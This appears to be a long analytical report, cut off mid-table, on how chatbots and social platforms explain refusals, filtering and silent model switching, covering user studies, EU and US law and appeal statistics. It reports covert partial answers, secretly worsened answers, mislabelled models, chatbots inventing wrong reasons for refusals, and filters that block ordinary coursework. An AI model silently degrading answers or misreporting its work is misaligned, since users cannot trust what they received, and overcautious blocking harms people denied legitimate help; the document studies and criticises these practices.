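Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal in 2024. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than refusals that explained or redirected.

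*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that used three of those styles. Its 480 participants, all in the United States, each read eight exchanges with a chatbot and rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7, for a total of 3,840 rated replies. Each participant saw four full answers and one of each kind of refusal. Every question looked harmless by itself, but each came with a motive that the participant was asked to adopt. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence.

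The table gives the average scores implied by the paper's regression results. High scores are bad in the frustration and disturbance columns.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Disturbance | Apparent transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 2.14 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 2.98 | 3.58 |
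| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.46 | 2.72 |

Adding a reason to a bare refusal raised ratings of how transparent users found the chatbot by about 1.5 points, but raised satisfaction by only about 0.8, because users were still annoyed that they hadn't got help.

Partial answers did much better than any open refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend them. But the partial answers they tested were "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and the instructions for writing them prohibited saying that anything was missing. One model reply to a chemistry question mentioned "several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions" and little else. Participants noticed that these replies fell short, rating them 1.34 points below full answers for compliance with the request. Yet they considered them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason.

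The refusal that people liked best also hid the fact that it was a refusal. This makes user ratings a dangerous guide for developers. A filter that quietly weakens answers might score well in the same survey, because participants rated each reply immediately and never had to rely on it. A toxicologist who relied on a vague answer might discover what it left out only later, or not at all.

The ratings are also a poor guide to whether a chatbot should have refused. Participants wanted the full answer even when they were given a bad motive. When they also scored how ethically appropriate each reply was, the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in scores, and the motive behind the question explained 0.04%.

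A developer could keep much of the appeal of a partial answer and still be honest by adding a sentence about what the answer leaves out. In the virus example, the chatbot could explain cell entry in general and add that it had omitted details about this virus. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version. It would probably score somewhat lower than the vague answer, but it would let the student look up the rest.

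### When explanations stop helping

People who use a chatbot for work may see the same refusal many times a day. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effect of repeated refusals on 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions with answers supposedly from an AI system and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Participants saw either no refusals, two or four. In half of the groups with refusals, the system added a reason, either that it couldn't find enough information or that it had found conflicting information.

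| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the drop in the effect was statistically significant. If the same holds for safety filters, explanations will least help the people whom filters interrupt most, such as the virologist using Fable 5 in June 2026. However, these refusals concerned missing knowledge, and the system repeated two stock phrases. Explanations with new information each time might stay helpful for longer.

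The participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points out of 5 less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues had used two AI models to generate a true and a false answer to each question. People who especially dislike uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users most irritated by an honest notice may therefore also be the most easily misled without it.

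Nahar and colleagues tested whether open refusals make a chatbot's other answers more credible and found no such effect. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate than the answers of a system that never refused. A developer might hope for the effect because refusals show that the chatbot doesn't answer everything.

Neither experiment included a fallback label, which is now the usual notice on Anthropic's most capable models. A label comes with an answer, so it may annoy people less than a refusal does, but the experiments didn't measure that difference.

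### Whether notices distress people

The earlier argument for sparing users in distress rested mostly on one programmer's irritation. Zheng and colleagues' study is better evidence, at least for ordinary users. Bare refusals disturbed people most, and giving a reason lowered the average disturbance score from 3.46 to 3.08. More information didn't make the experience worse. But the participants were role-playing and lost nothing when the chatbot refused them.

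*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user remembered feeling ashamed the first time the chatbot called a subject inappropriate. Another was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot told them to see a doctor. This user felt watched and began to wonder what would happen to the information. One professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

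These accounts show that a refusal can hurt a vulnerable person, but not that silence would hurt less. The user who felt shame had also received soft refusals, in which the chatbot changes the subject while seeming to carry on the conversation, and came to prefer blunt ones. The user said soft refusals were "camouflaged" and made it harder to work out what was going on, while a blunt refusal at least made it clear that something in the message had set off the system.

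In the survey, users rated the refusals they considered at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), where 4 is neutral. The two groups combined rated the long-term effects as better than the immediate ones. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves, and most of the scenarios came from news reports and Reddit threads, where bad experiences are overrepresented.

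Users in the interviews wanted wording that attributed the limitation to the system rather than to them. One praised the companion app Replika for telling people that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. That wording is kind, but it would be untrue if a company had deliberately set a filter to block the topic. A developer can avoid blaming the user without inventing an excuse, for example by writing "Our filter is strict about this subject."

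Participants also wanted to be told a chatbot's limits before they confided in it. One professional described telling every new patient that she must act if she believes they are going to kill themselves. A patient who knows this in advance may still be upset when she acts, but won't feel betrayed. For users in crisis, explaining the limits at the start may matter more than the notice itself.

### Explanations after a removed post

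Social media offers much more data on how people behave after a moderation notice. Most of it comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators often explain in public why they removed a post. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied these explanations in 2019 and found that they can encourage people to stay involved. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) also cites research in which explanations made people less likely to break the rules again.

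According to research summarized in *3D4ALL* (2021), users who get no explanation for a removal may consider it unfair and post less or leave, while those who know the guidelines or get an explanation are more likely to think it fair.

Observational data can't establish that the explanation caused the better behaviour, because moderators choose who gets one. Suppose they write to newcomers who have made an honest mistake and say nothing to spammers. The newcomers would break fewer rules afterwards than the spammers even if they never read the message.

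It is also hard to tell what people have learned from an explanation. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, point out that someone who keeps posting after receiving one may have accepted the rule or found a way around it. Their analysis of nearly 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 can't separate the two either. They count people as compliant if their posting doesn't collapse and moderators don't keep removing their posts, which would include a user who had learned to disguise forbidden posts. Chatbot developers face the same difficulty when a chemist rewords a question until it gets through.

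Zhou and colleagues identified removals from the messages that moderators left, so they could compare different kinds of message but not the effect of sending a message with that of sending none. People complied most and withdrew least after a message from an automated account, and withdrew most after one from a shared "modteam" account. This is mildly reassuring for chatbot developers, whose notices are nearly all automatic, although Reddit moderators may give bots the simpler cases.

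Longer explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance after routine removals, but could backfire after removals for serious offences. Few of these patterns were robust, since only 33 of the 480 combinations tested remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, a friendly paragraph that suits a student with a homework question may be wrong for someone the filter has correctly caught asking for malware.

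Chatbot developers could get better evidence fairly easily because they control the notices. They could show a reason to a random half of the people whose requests a filter stops, then compare how many in each group finish their task and how many keep probing the filter. Moderators on Reddit can't easily do this, and researchers outside the companies can't do it at all.

### Complaints about AI tools

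*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, examines what companies told users about moderation in generative AI products and what users complained about. The researchers first read the policies of 14 tools that produce text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They saved 51 web pages in late 2024 and found moderation rules on 44 of them, scattered across terms of service, usage policies and support pages. The companies described at length what they prohibited but gave little detail on how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

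The second part of the study examined more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in six of the tools when people used them for creative work. Users reported that the filters generally stopped plainly malicious requests. They also said the filters blocked violence in historical fiction, misread ambiguous words, and sometimes rejected a request they had previously allowed. The explanations were often too generic to help users fix the problem. A moderation expert quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) made the same complaint about TikTok, whose notices cited a breach of the Community Guidelines without identifying the rule.

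People post on Reddit when something has gone wrong, so Gao and colleagues can't say how often filters make these mistakes, but they can show the effects. One user, quoted in a University of Chicago article about the research, wrote of being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". Developers' false positive rates leave out the requests this person never sent, and so does the rough test in the previous section, which counts only blocked requests. Better notices might bring some such users back by showing them that the filter covers a narrower range of requests than they feared.

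The researchers recommend giving meaningful feedback on each decision, using warnings instead of blocks where possible, and publishing the rules, including lists of banned terms. The first two would help honest users with little downside. A list of banned terms would help novelists, but evaders could use it to avoid the listed words, so it may suit a filter on violent fiction but not one on weapons.

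### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, including when they decline a request. In the January 2026 version of its document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining, though Claude doesn't have to give its reasons. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to pass off a watered-down result as the real thing.

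Five months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard on frontier AI development. Anthropic's software made the answers worse, so Claude hadn't chosen to deceive anyone. But users still got secretly worsened answers, which the constitution forbids Claude to give. A company that considers this dishonest in a model can hardly accept it in the system around the model.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company changed the style of refusal recommended in its Model Spec to safe completion, expecting "more helpful and transparent" replies near safety boundaries. Safe completions resemble the partial answers that participants liked in Zheng and colleagues' study, so they are transparent only if the model mentions what it has left out. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

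The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also assured users that they could always get "a transparent experience" in the company's own products. It encouraged businesses building on the API to follow the same principles but didn't require them to. ChatGPT, which seems to have shown some subscribers the wrong model's name in August 2026, is one of OpenAI's own products.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it. That is reasonable for model behaviour, which training can only shape imperfectly, but it is a weaker excuse for an inaccurate notice or model label, which ordinary software displays and engineers can correct.

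### Why the chatbot may give the wrong reason

Users who see a response blocked without explanation often ask the chatbot what happened. The model may have no record of what an outside filter did, so its answer may sound confident but be wrong.

Suppose a paragraph in the student's lecture notes set off the filter. The chatbot, seeing only a question about a virus, might say that it can't discuss viruses. The student would then stop asking about them, even though deleting one page would have solved the problem. After a fallback, a different model may be answering, and it may have no information about the switch.

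Models can also misdescribe their own refusals. Tang and colleagues interviewed a woman who had been discussing the ritual use of a prayer with a chatbot when it said it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. A reason like that shows the user that the system has misunderstood, so the user can correct it, but it doesn't reliably show what triggered the refusal.

The developer's software should write the notice from the filter's record. The developer could also pass that record to the model, so that it gives the same explanation if the user asks. If the developer doesn't want to reveal why the output was filtered, the model should say that it doesn't know or can't discuss it.

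### A notice for a biology student

The following invented notice is for the student with the virus question and the lecture notes, after Fable 5's biology filter has wrongly sent the question to Claude Opus 5:

> Our automatic biology filter flagged this conversation, so Claude Opus 5 wrote this answer instead of Fable 5. It may be less detailed. The filter is strict and often flags ordinary coursework, so a flag doesn't mean you did anything wrong. It checks attached files as well as questions. You can use this answer, or change the question or remove a file and try Fable 5 again. If you think the filter made a mistake, you can report it. We use reports to improve the filter but can't reply to each one.

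The notice starts with the name of the model because that affects how much the student should rely on the answer. A student who reads no further still knows that a weaker model wrote the answer.

The student learns from the word "biology" which part of their work the filter affects. The word is of almost no use to someone trying to evade the filter, who already knows what they asked about. "Automatic" means that no staff member has read the conversation and judged it. That may ease the feeling of being watched that Tang and colleagues' interviewee described, but the developer should use the word only if it's true.

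The sentence about coursework attributes the limitation to the filter, as users in those interviews wanted, and it gives the real cause, which Replika's message did not. It is also consistent with the earlier example, in which about nine in ten flagged requests were harmless.

Students are unlikely to guess that a filter scans their lecture notes. Anthropic already discloses this on its help page, so repeating it in the notice gives people trying to evade the filter no new information. The notice doesn't identify the paragraph or phrase that triggered the filter. Identifying it would help someone probing the filter much more than it would help the student.

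The choices come next because a notice without them only explains the student's problem. Trying again takes the student a minute. Offering that choice also invites evaders to try again, but they would do that anyway, and the developer can still count the attempts. The last two sentences tell the student how to report the mistake and not to expect a reply.

At 90 words, the notice is too long to show every time. If Nahar and colleagues' result applies here, the explanation will have lost most of its effect by the fourth flag in an evening of revision. From the second flag on, the app could shorten the notice to "Opus 5 answered (biology filter)", with a link to the full text and an offer to keep the rest of the conversation on Opus 5.

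## What the law requires developers to tell users

No law clearly requires a developer to show the biology student such a notice. The closest requirement is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online intermediaries, which makes social networks tell people why they removed or hid their posts. Whether the DSA also covers a chatbot's filter depends largely on who supplied the blocked text.

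### Five duties in the Digital Services Act

The DSA governs intermediary services, which carry, store or search information for other people. It gives the most duties to the services with the most influence over what the public sees (Council of the European Union, 2022). A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public at the user's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its database of moderation decisions gives cloud storage as an example of hosting, and app stores and social networks as examples of platforms.

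| Article | What the company must do | Which services it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its restrictions and moderation tools in its terms | All intermediary services |
| 15 | Publish a yearly report on its moderation | All intermediary services except small firms |
| 17 | Give the user a statement of reasons for each restriction | Hosting services, including platforms |
| 20 | Run a free internal complaints system | Online platforms except small firms |
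| 21 | Engage with an outside dispute body if the user chooses one | Online platforms except small firms |

All five concern "content moderation" or something close to it. The DSA defines the term as detecting and addressing content "provided by recipients of the service" that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. This includes removing content, demoting posts and suspending accounts.

Under Article 14, a company's terms must describe in plain language its moderation tools, "including algorithmic decision-making". The company must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. In effect, it must disclose that filters exist and roughly what they cover.

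Article 15 also requires the yearly report to include indicators of how accurate the company's automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. The article doesn't define the error rate, so it's unclear whether the rate for the filter in the earlier example would be 1% or 91%.

Article 17 of the DSA contains the duty closest to an event notice. The service must give the user a statement no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement must identify the restriction and how long it will last, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule the user broke and how to contest the decision. Article 17 does not require the service to disclose thresholds or training data, so the DSA is close to the middle position for the services it binds.

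Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act give a platform's users a way to appeal, which Anthropic's "Send feedback" button does not. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. If the complaint fails, the user can take it to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days. If the user wins there, the platform pays the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

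### The exception for spam

Article 17 has an exception that addresses the worry about evasion. A company does not have to give a statement of reasons when it restricts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam. *Chapter III*, an annotated edition of these articles by the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes the recital (an explanatory paragraph that accompanies the law) for this exception. According to the recital, the exception is for people who deliberately manipulate a service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. A spammer who learned why some messages had been blocked could rewrite later ones to get past the filter.

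Legislators accepted the argument for withholding, but only for content that is deceptive, commercial and sent in bulk. Someone who sends a chatbot 500 disguised questions about nerve agents is deceptive and persistent but isn't advertising anything, so the exception wouldn't cover them even if Article 17 applied to chatbots. A company also can't avoid the duty to explain by arguing that an explanation would help a particular evader.

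The statement only has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", so a company can name the rule and say that software detected the breach without giving the score that triggered the detection.

### Danny Mekić against X

A Dutch judge considered Article 17 in a case involving Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam and a paying subscriber to X (formerly Twitter). In October 2023, Mekić shared a news story about critics of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software flagged the post as possible child abuse material and restricted his whole account. His name stopped appearing in search suggestions, and his posts stopped appearing in search results and in the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out from other users.

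Mekić emailed X and got an automatic reply. Three months later, after he had sued, X's lawyers confirmed the restriction and admitted that the post had broken no rule. He represented himself in the EU's small claims procedure, and the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled in July. X had several arguments for why it owed him nothing more:

- **It had already explained itself, in three messages.** The judge found that the first contained none of the required information. X couldn't prove that the second had arrived, and it was too general anyway. The third omitted how to contest the decision.
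- **It had restricted an account, and Article 17 covers specific items.** The judge answered that hiding a whole account also hides each post in it.
- **Explaining every decision would be disproportionate on a service of its size.** X had offered no evidence for this, and the judge noted that the DSA demands more transparency from large platforms.
- **It was looking for child abuse material.** The judge agreed that this was very important, but Mekić's post contained none.

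Leerssen (2024) argues in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that X's proportionality argument had no clear basis in the law, because Article 17 has no general exception and no proportionality test. He has raised the concern that explanations could help spammers and criminals get around moderation, but he considers it mostly theoretical for now, since major platforms often fail to give explanations. If the duty to explain became too heavy, he suggests, judges could exempt trivial restrictions or read the spam exception more broadly.

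The technology blog Techdirt criticized the ruling, objecting that sites would have to explain themselves to trolls and that the law appeared to prohibit shadow banning even malicious users. The law does seem to prohibit this, except against spammers. But Mekić's case shows the danger of allowing shadow bans, because X's software couldn't distinguish a critic of a child protection law from someone sharing child abuse images.

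Mekić won $1.87 for breach of contract, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. The court also awarded him €162.43 in costs and ordered X to give him a proper point of contact. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court declared a violation of Article 17, which slightly overstates the result. The judge found a violation but refused to declare it formally, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from it. A company can therefore withhold its reasons until a user sues and lose very little.

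Mekić got further in a second case, which he brought under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that lets people see the data a company holds about them. The court ordered X to disclose what had led to the automated decision, as well as the labels and "reputation scores" on his account and notes from Guano, X's internal log of moderation actions. It set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that X offered him some of this information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and that he refused.

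X later released the notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets and the risk that people would get around its systems. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on these redactions on 14 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) says the judges read the full notes and considered the deletions section by section. X couldn't explain how showing Mekić the labels on his own account would help anyone evade its filters, and the judges didn't accept a general risk as a reason. They did let X give only the day of each automated action, since people who run bots could learn from the exact times how fast its systems respond.

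This treats evasion more carefully than the 2024 ruling did, because the judges asked what each item would reveal. It also fits *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion on the right of access by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos. They argue that Guano data shows the results of moderation without directly revealing its logic, and that nobody is likely to reconstruct that logic from Mekić's records. Records pooled from thousands of accounts might reveal more.

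The right of access could matter a great deal to chatbot users, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the blocked text. If a developer records that a classifier flagged a subscriber, or keeps a trust score for the account, that information is personal data, and a subscriber in the EU can ask for it. The company normally has a month to answer. That is too slow for someone who needs help with a homework question, but it would suit the ChatGPT subscribers to whom OpenAI refused details of its account checks in August 2026.

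### Do these rules reach a chatbot's filter?

Article 17 is hard to apply to an output filter because it covers restrictions on information that the user provided. Mekić wrote the post that X hid, but a chatbot's user writes only the question, and the developer's model generates the reply. For this reason, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how three chatbots handled questions about elections, calls the extension of content moderation to chatbots "not self-evident". The recitals to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also distinguish users' information from information that comes from the provider itself, although in a passage about liability.

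A lawyer for the user could instead start from the prompt, which the user did provide and the chatbot stores in the conversation history. If a filter stops the request because the prompt breaks the usage policy, the developer has arguably suspended part of the service, which is one of the restrictions that Article 17 lists. Stanusch and colleagues give this argument some support by distinguishing "active" moderation, in which an extra layer on top of the model blocks a response, from "passive" moderation through training. A separate filter that reads a prompt and stops the reply looks a lot like a platform's moderation system.

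This argument works only if answering questions counts as hosting, which still has to be shown. Storing a conversation is hosting, but writing a reply is a different activity. Where the DSA covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those services.

Article 17 also might not cover requests blocked as a safety margin. It applies when a company acts on the ground that the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that it believes are probably harmless, and OpenAI tells users that a notice doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. Either company could argue that Article 17 didn't apply because it had blocked the request as a precaution. If that argument succeeded, the company would perversely owe an explanation to users it suspected of breaking its rules but not to users it believed were probably innocent.

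The Mekić ruling only partly closes this gap. Mekić's post had also broken no rule, and the judge still applied Article 17. But X had restricted him because it suspected a breach, and a developer whose filter has a wide safety margin could claim that it suspected no breach.

Article 17 probably doesn't cover silent weakening either. It is the closest thing a chatbot has to shadow banning, but the developer is weakening its own answer, not the user's content. Account suspensions fit the article much more easily. If the developer stores a user's conversations and closes the account because of what the user typed, it has restricted a hosting service on the ground of information that the user provided.

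### A blocked answer and a removed link

Suppose the biology student uses ChatGPT in Germany. ChatGPT answers her first question about the virus, and she publishes that conversation through a public link for her study group. A filter then blocks her second question. The next day, OpenAI disables the link because an automated check classified the page as breaking OpenAI's usage policy. The table shows how the DSA would probably treat the blocked question and the disabled link.

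| | Blocked answer | Removed link |
|---|---|---|
| Who provided the information | She wrote the question, but the model would have written the reply | She did, by asking OpenAI to store and display the page |
| Must the terms describe the filter? (Article 14) | Arguably | Yes |
| Does she get a statement of reasons? (Article 17) | Probably not | Yes |
| Can she use the complaints system and an outside body? (Articles 20 and 21) | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

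The model wrote much of the shared page, but the student chose to publish it, so she arguably provided all of it. OpenAI would owe her something like this invented statement:

> On 3 November we disabled your shared link in all countries indefinitely. Our automated system found instructions for growing a virus on the page. We believe these violate the biology section of our usage policy, which prohibits practical help with dangerous viruses. You can contest this decision by replying to this message or in court.

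Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that much to a consumer whose question a filter has blocked.

The student probably couldn't use Articles 20 and 21, because they bind only online platforms. A service isn't a platform if public sharing is a "minor and purely ancillary feature" that can't work without the main service. The DSA's recitals give the comments section of an online newspaper as an example, and a chatbot's share button seems similar, even though letting anyone with her link open the page may count as spreading it to the public. A public gallery of user-built chatbots would be harder to call minor. If the student had posted the same text on Reddit and Reddit had removed it, she would have had all of these rights.

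The blocked answer may well matter more to her, because she can quickly copy the shared conversation into an email but can't easily replace the help she didn't get. Legislators gave the link stronger protection because they were thinking about public speech, and they drafted the DSA before ChatGPT existed.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million.

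The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, but it also answers many questions from its training. The Commission therefore called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

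It's unclear how far the rules for search engines apply to the rest of ChatGPT. The student might ask about the virus twice, and ChatGPT might search the web the first time and answer from memory the second. One filter could block both replies with the same message, yet only the first request clearly involved a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. The Commission might eventually designate the chat function too. Until then, Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating that function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

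By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with the added duties for services of this size:

- assess the serious risks that its service creates for society, every year and before it launches features likely to affect those risks critically
- take reasonable measures against those risks
- pay for an independent audit each year
- give data to regulators and to approved outside researchers
- set up a compliance team that is independent of the rest of the business
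- publish more about its moderation and its advertising.

None of these gives the student a notice. A search engine isn't automatically a hosting service, so the designation doesn't make Articles 17, 20 or 21 apply. Articles 14 and 15 already applied to ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI and the Commission have both treated as an ordinary search engine since 2024.

The new duties could still expose filters to outside scrutiny. OpenAI has to assess risks to fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information. A filter that stopped most virology questions across the EU could plausibly be such a risk. An auditor could then ask how many harmless questions it blocks, and a researcher might get the data to check. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, points out that researchers' access comes with safeguards for trade secrets, and that companies have little guidance on assessing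 a product that changes as often as an AI model does. The August decision didn't cover Claude, so Anthropic's similar filters aren't subject to this scrutiny for now.

### Silent model switching and consumer law

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a chatbot that switched models without telling the user. The nearest ruling is the other half of Mekić's case, which rested on consumer law. The DSA leaves consumer law in force, and consumer law applies whether the user or the company wrote the text.

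X's terms allowed it to stop providing paid features "with or without notice", at its sole discretion. The Court of Amsterdam held that this term was unfair under an EU directive on consumer contracts, so X couldn't rely on it. The restriction therefore breached the contract, even though Mekić could still post and read as usual.

A ChatGPT or Claude subscriber who pays for a particular model and secretly gets a weaker one could make much the same argument. The developer's best defence would be a clear term stating when it switches models and why. The directive restricts changes made without a valid reason, and keeping weapons instructions from the public is a good reason. The Mekić ruling is a small claims decision that other judges don't have to follow. It also protects only consumers, so a business using the API would have to rely on its own contract.

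Under the Amsterdam judge's method, someone on a $200 monthly plan who got the wrong model for four days would recover only about $27. Courts can award more if they find other harm. Leerssen mentions a Belgian court that applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and ordered Meta to pay a member of the European Parliament €27,279.03 for limiting his visibility without telling him.

EU law on unfair commercial practices may be a greater threat to developers, because regulators can enforce it on behalf of all consumers at once. It prohibits giving consumers false information about a product's main characteristics and hiding information they need to decide whether to buy it. If ChatGPT did label a smaller model's replies as GPT-5.6 Sol, as one subscriber reported, the ban on false information looks relevant. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices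 under a similarly broad law.

A useful precedent is the €25 million fine Apple agreed to pay in France in 2020 for not telling iPhone owners that a software update could slow down phones with old batteries. Apple was fined even though it had a reasonable technical motive, which was to prevent sudden shutdowns. Unlike Apple, Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard for Fable 5, but only in the system card, and EU law can treat information that a company presents unclearly as omitted.

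### What developers may redact for security

Two newer laws deal with AI developers directly, and both let them keep security details from the public. The EU's AI Act covers makers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

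The AI Act also requires model makers to tell the businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. A filter that sends a hospital's questions to a weaker model could reasonably count as a limitation. The Act does not give the hospital's patients the same right to this information. It normally requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, but not that a filter has changed its answer.

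California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

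That last requirement is a good model for filters. A developer could publish "We have removed the thresholds for our biology filter because they would help people evade it", and readers would at least know what was missing. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires developers to notify users when a filter stops their requests.

### American limits on compelled explanations

The First Amendment would constrain an American state that wanted to copy Article 17, because it restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to ban it. A 2021 Florida law required large platforms to give users a "thorough rationale" for each removal. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked that requirement in 2022, reasoning that the burden of writing millions of explanations, with heavy damages for inadequate ones, could deter platforms from moderating at all. It was much less concerned about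 requiring platforms to publish their general rules. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and upheld a Texas law that required an explanation and an appeal for each removal.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither court had considered everything the laws might cover. The majority wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally protected expression. It told the lower courts to ask whether requiring platforms to explain individual decisions unduly burdens that expression. The test comes from a 1985 case, *Zauderer*, which lets the government require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome.

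Two months after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that these reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. Telling a chatbot user that a filter classed their request as "biology" is far less controversial, but telling them that they sought "extremist" material might raise the same problem.

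Nobody knows yet whether a chatbot's filter gets the same constitutional protection as a platform's choices about posts. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether that protection covers decisions a company hands over to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If other courts do the same, developers will find it harder to resist a duty to explain.

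The burden would also be lighter for a chatbot developer than for the platforms in Florida, because software can fill in a notice automatically, as Anthropic's already does for API customers. The name of the model that wrote a reply should be the easiest disclosure to defend, because it is a plain fact about what the customer received.

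## What appeals and transparency reports have shown

Social media companies in the EU have been explaining their decisions and hearing appeals under the DSA for more than two years. Appeals have corrected millions of decisions, but the published figures are a poor guide to how often the platforms' filters go wrong.

### Appeals inside the platforms

A user who disagrees with a moderation decision normally complains to the platform first. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions this way in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

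In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the reports that the largest services published for the second half of 2025. Where the services disclosed outcomes, they had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. The reversal rate varies widely between companies.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
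| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The nearly fivefold gap between TikTok and YouTube may reflect weaker complaints to YouTube rather than more mistakes by TikTok. In the same six months, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of the total for all these services. Its reviewers may also be more reluctant to overrule a first decision.

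Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. Meta's *Appealed content* warns against treating the company's count of appeals as a measure of accuracy, saying that people appeal for many reasons. Meta has an obvious interest in giving that warning, but the arithmetic supports it.

### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

In the earlier example of a million chatbot requests, the filter flagged 9,990 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones. If every user can appeal a flag and the reviewers never make a mistake, the reversal rate depends on who appeals.

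| Who appeals | Harmless requests appealed | Harmful requests appealed | Reversal rate |
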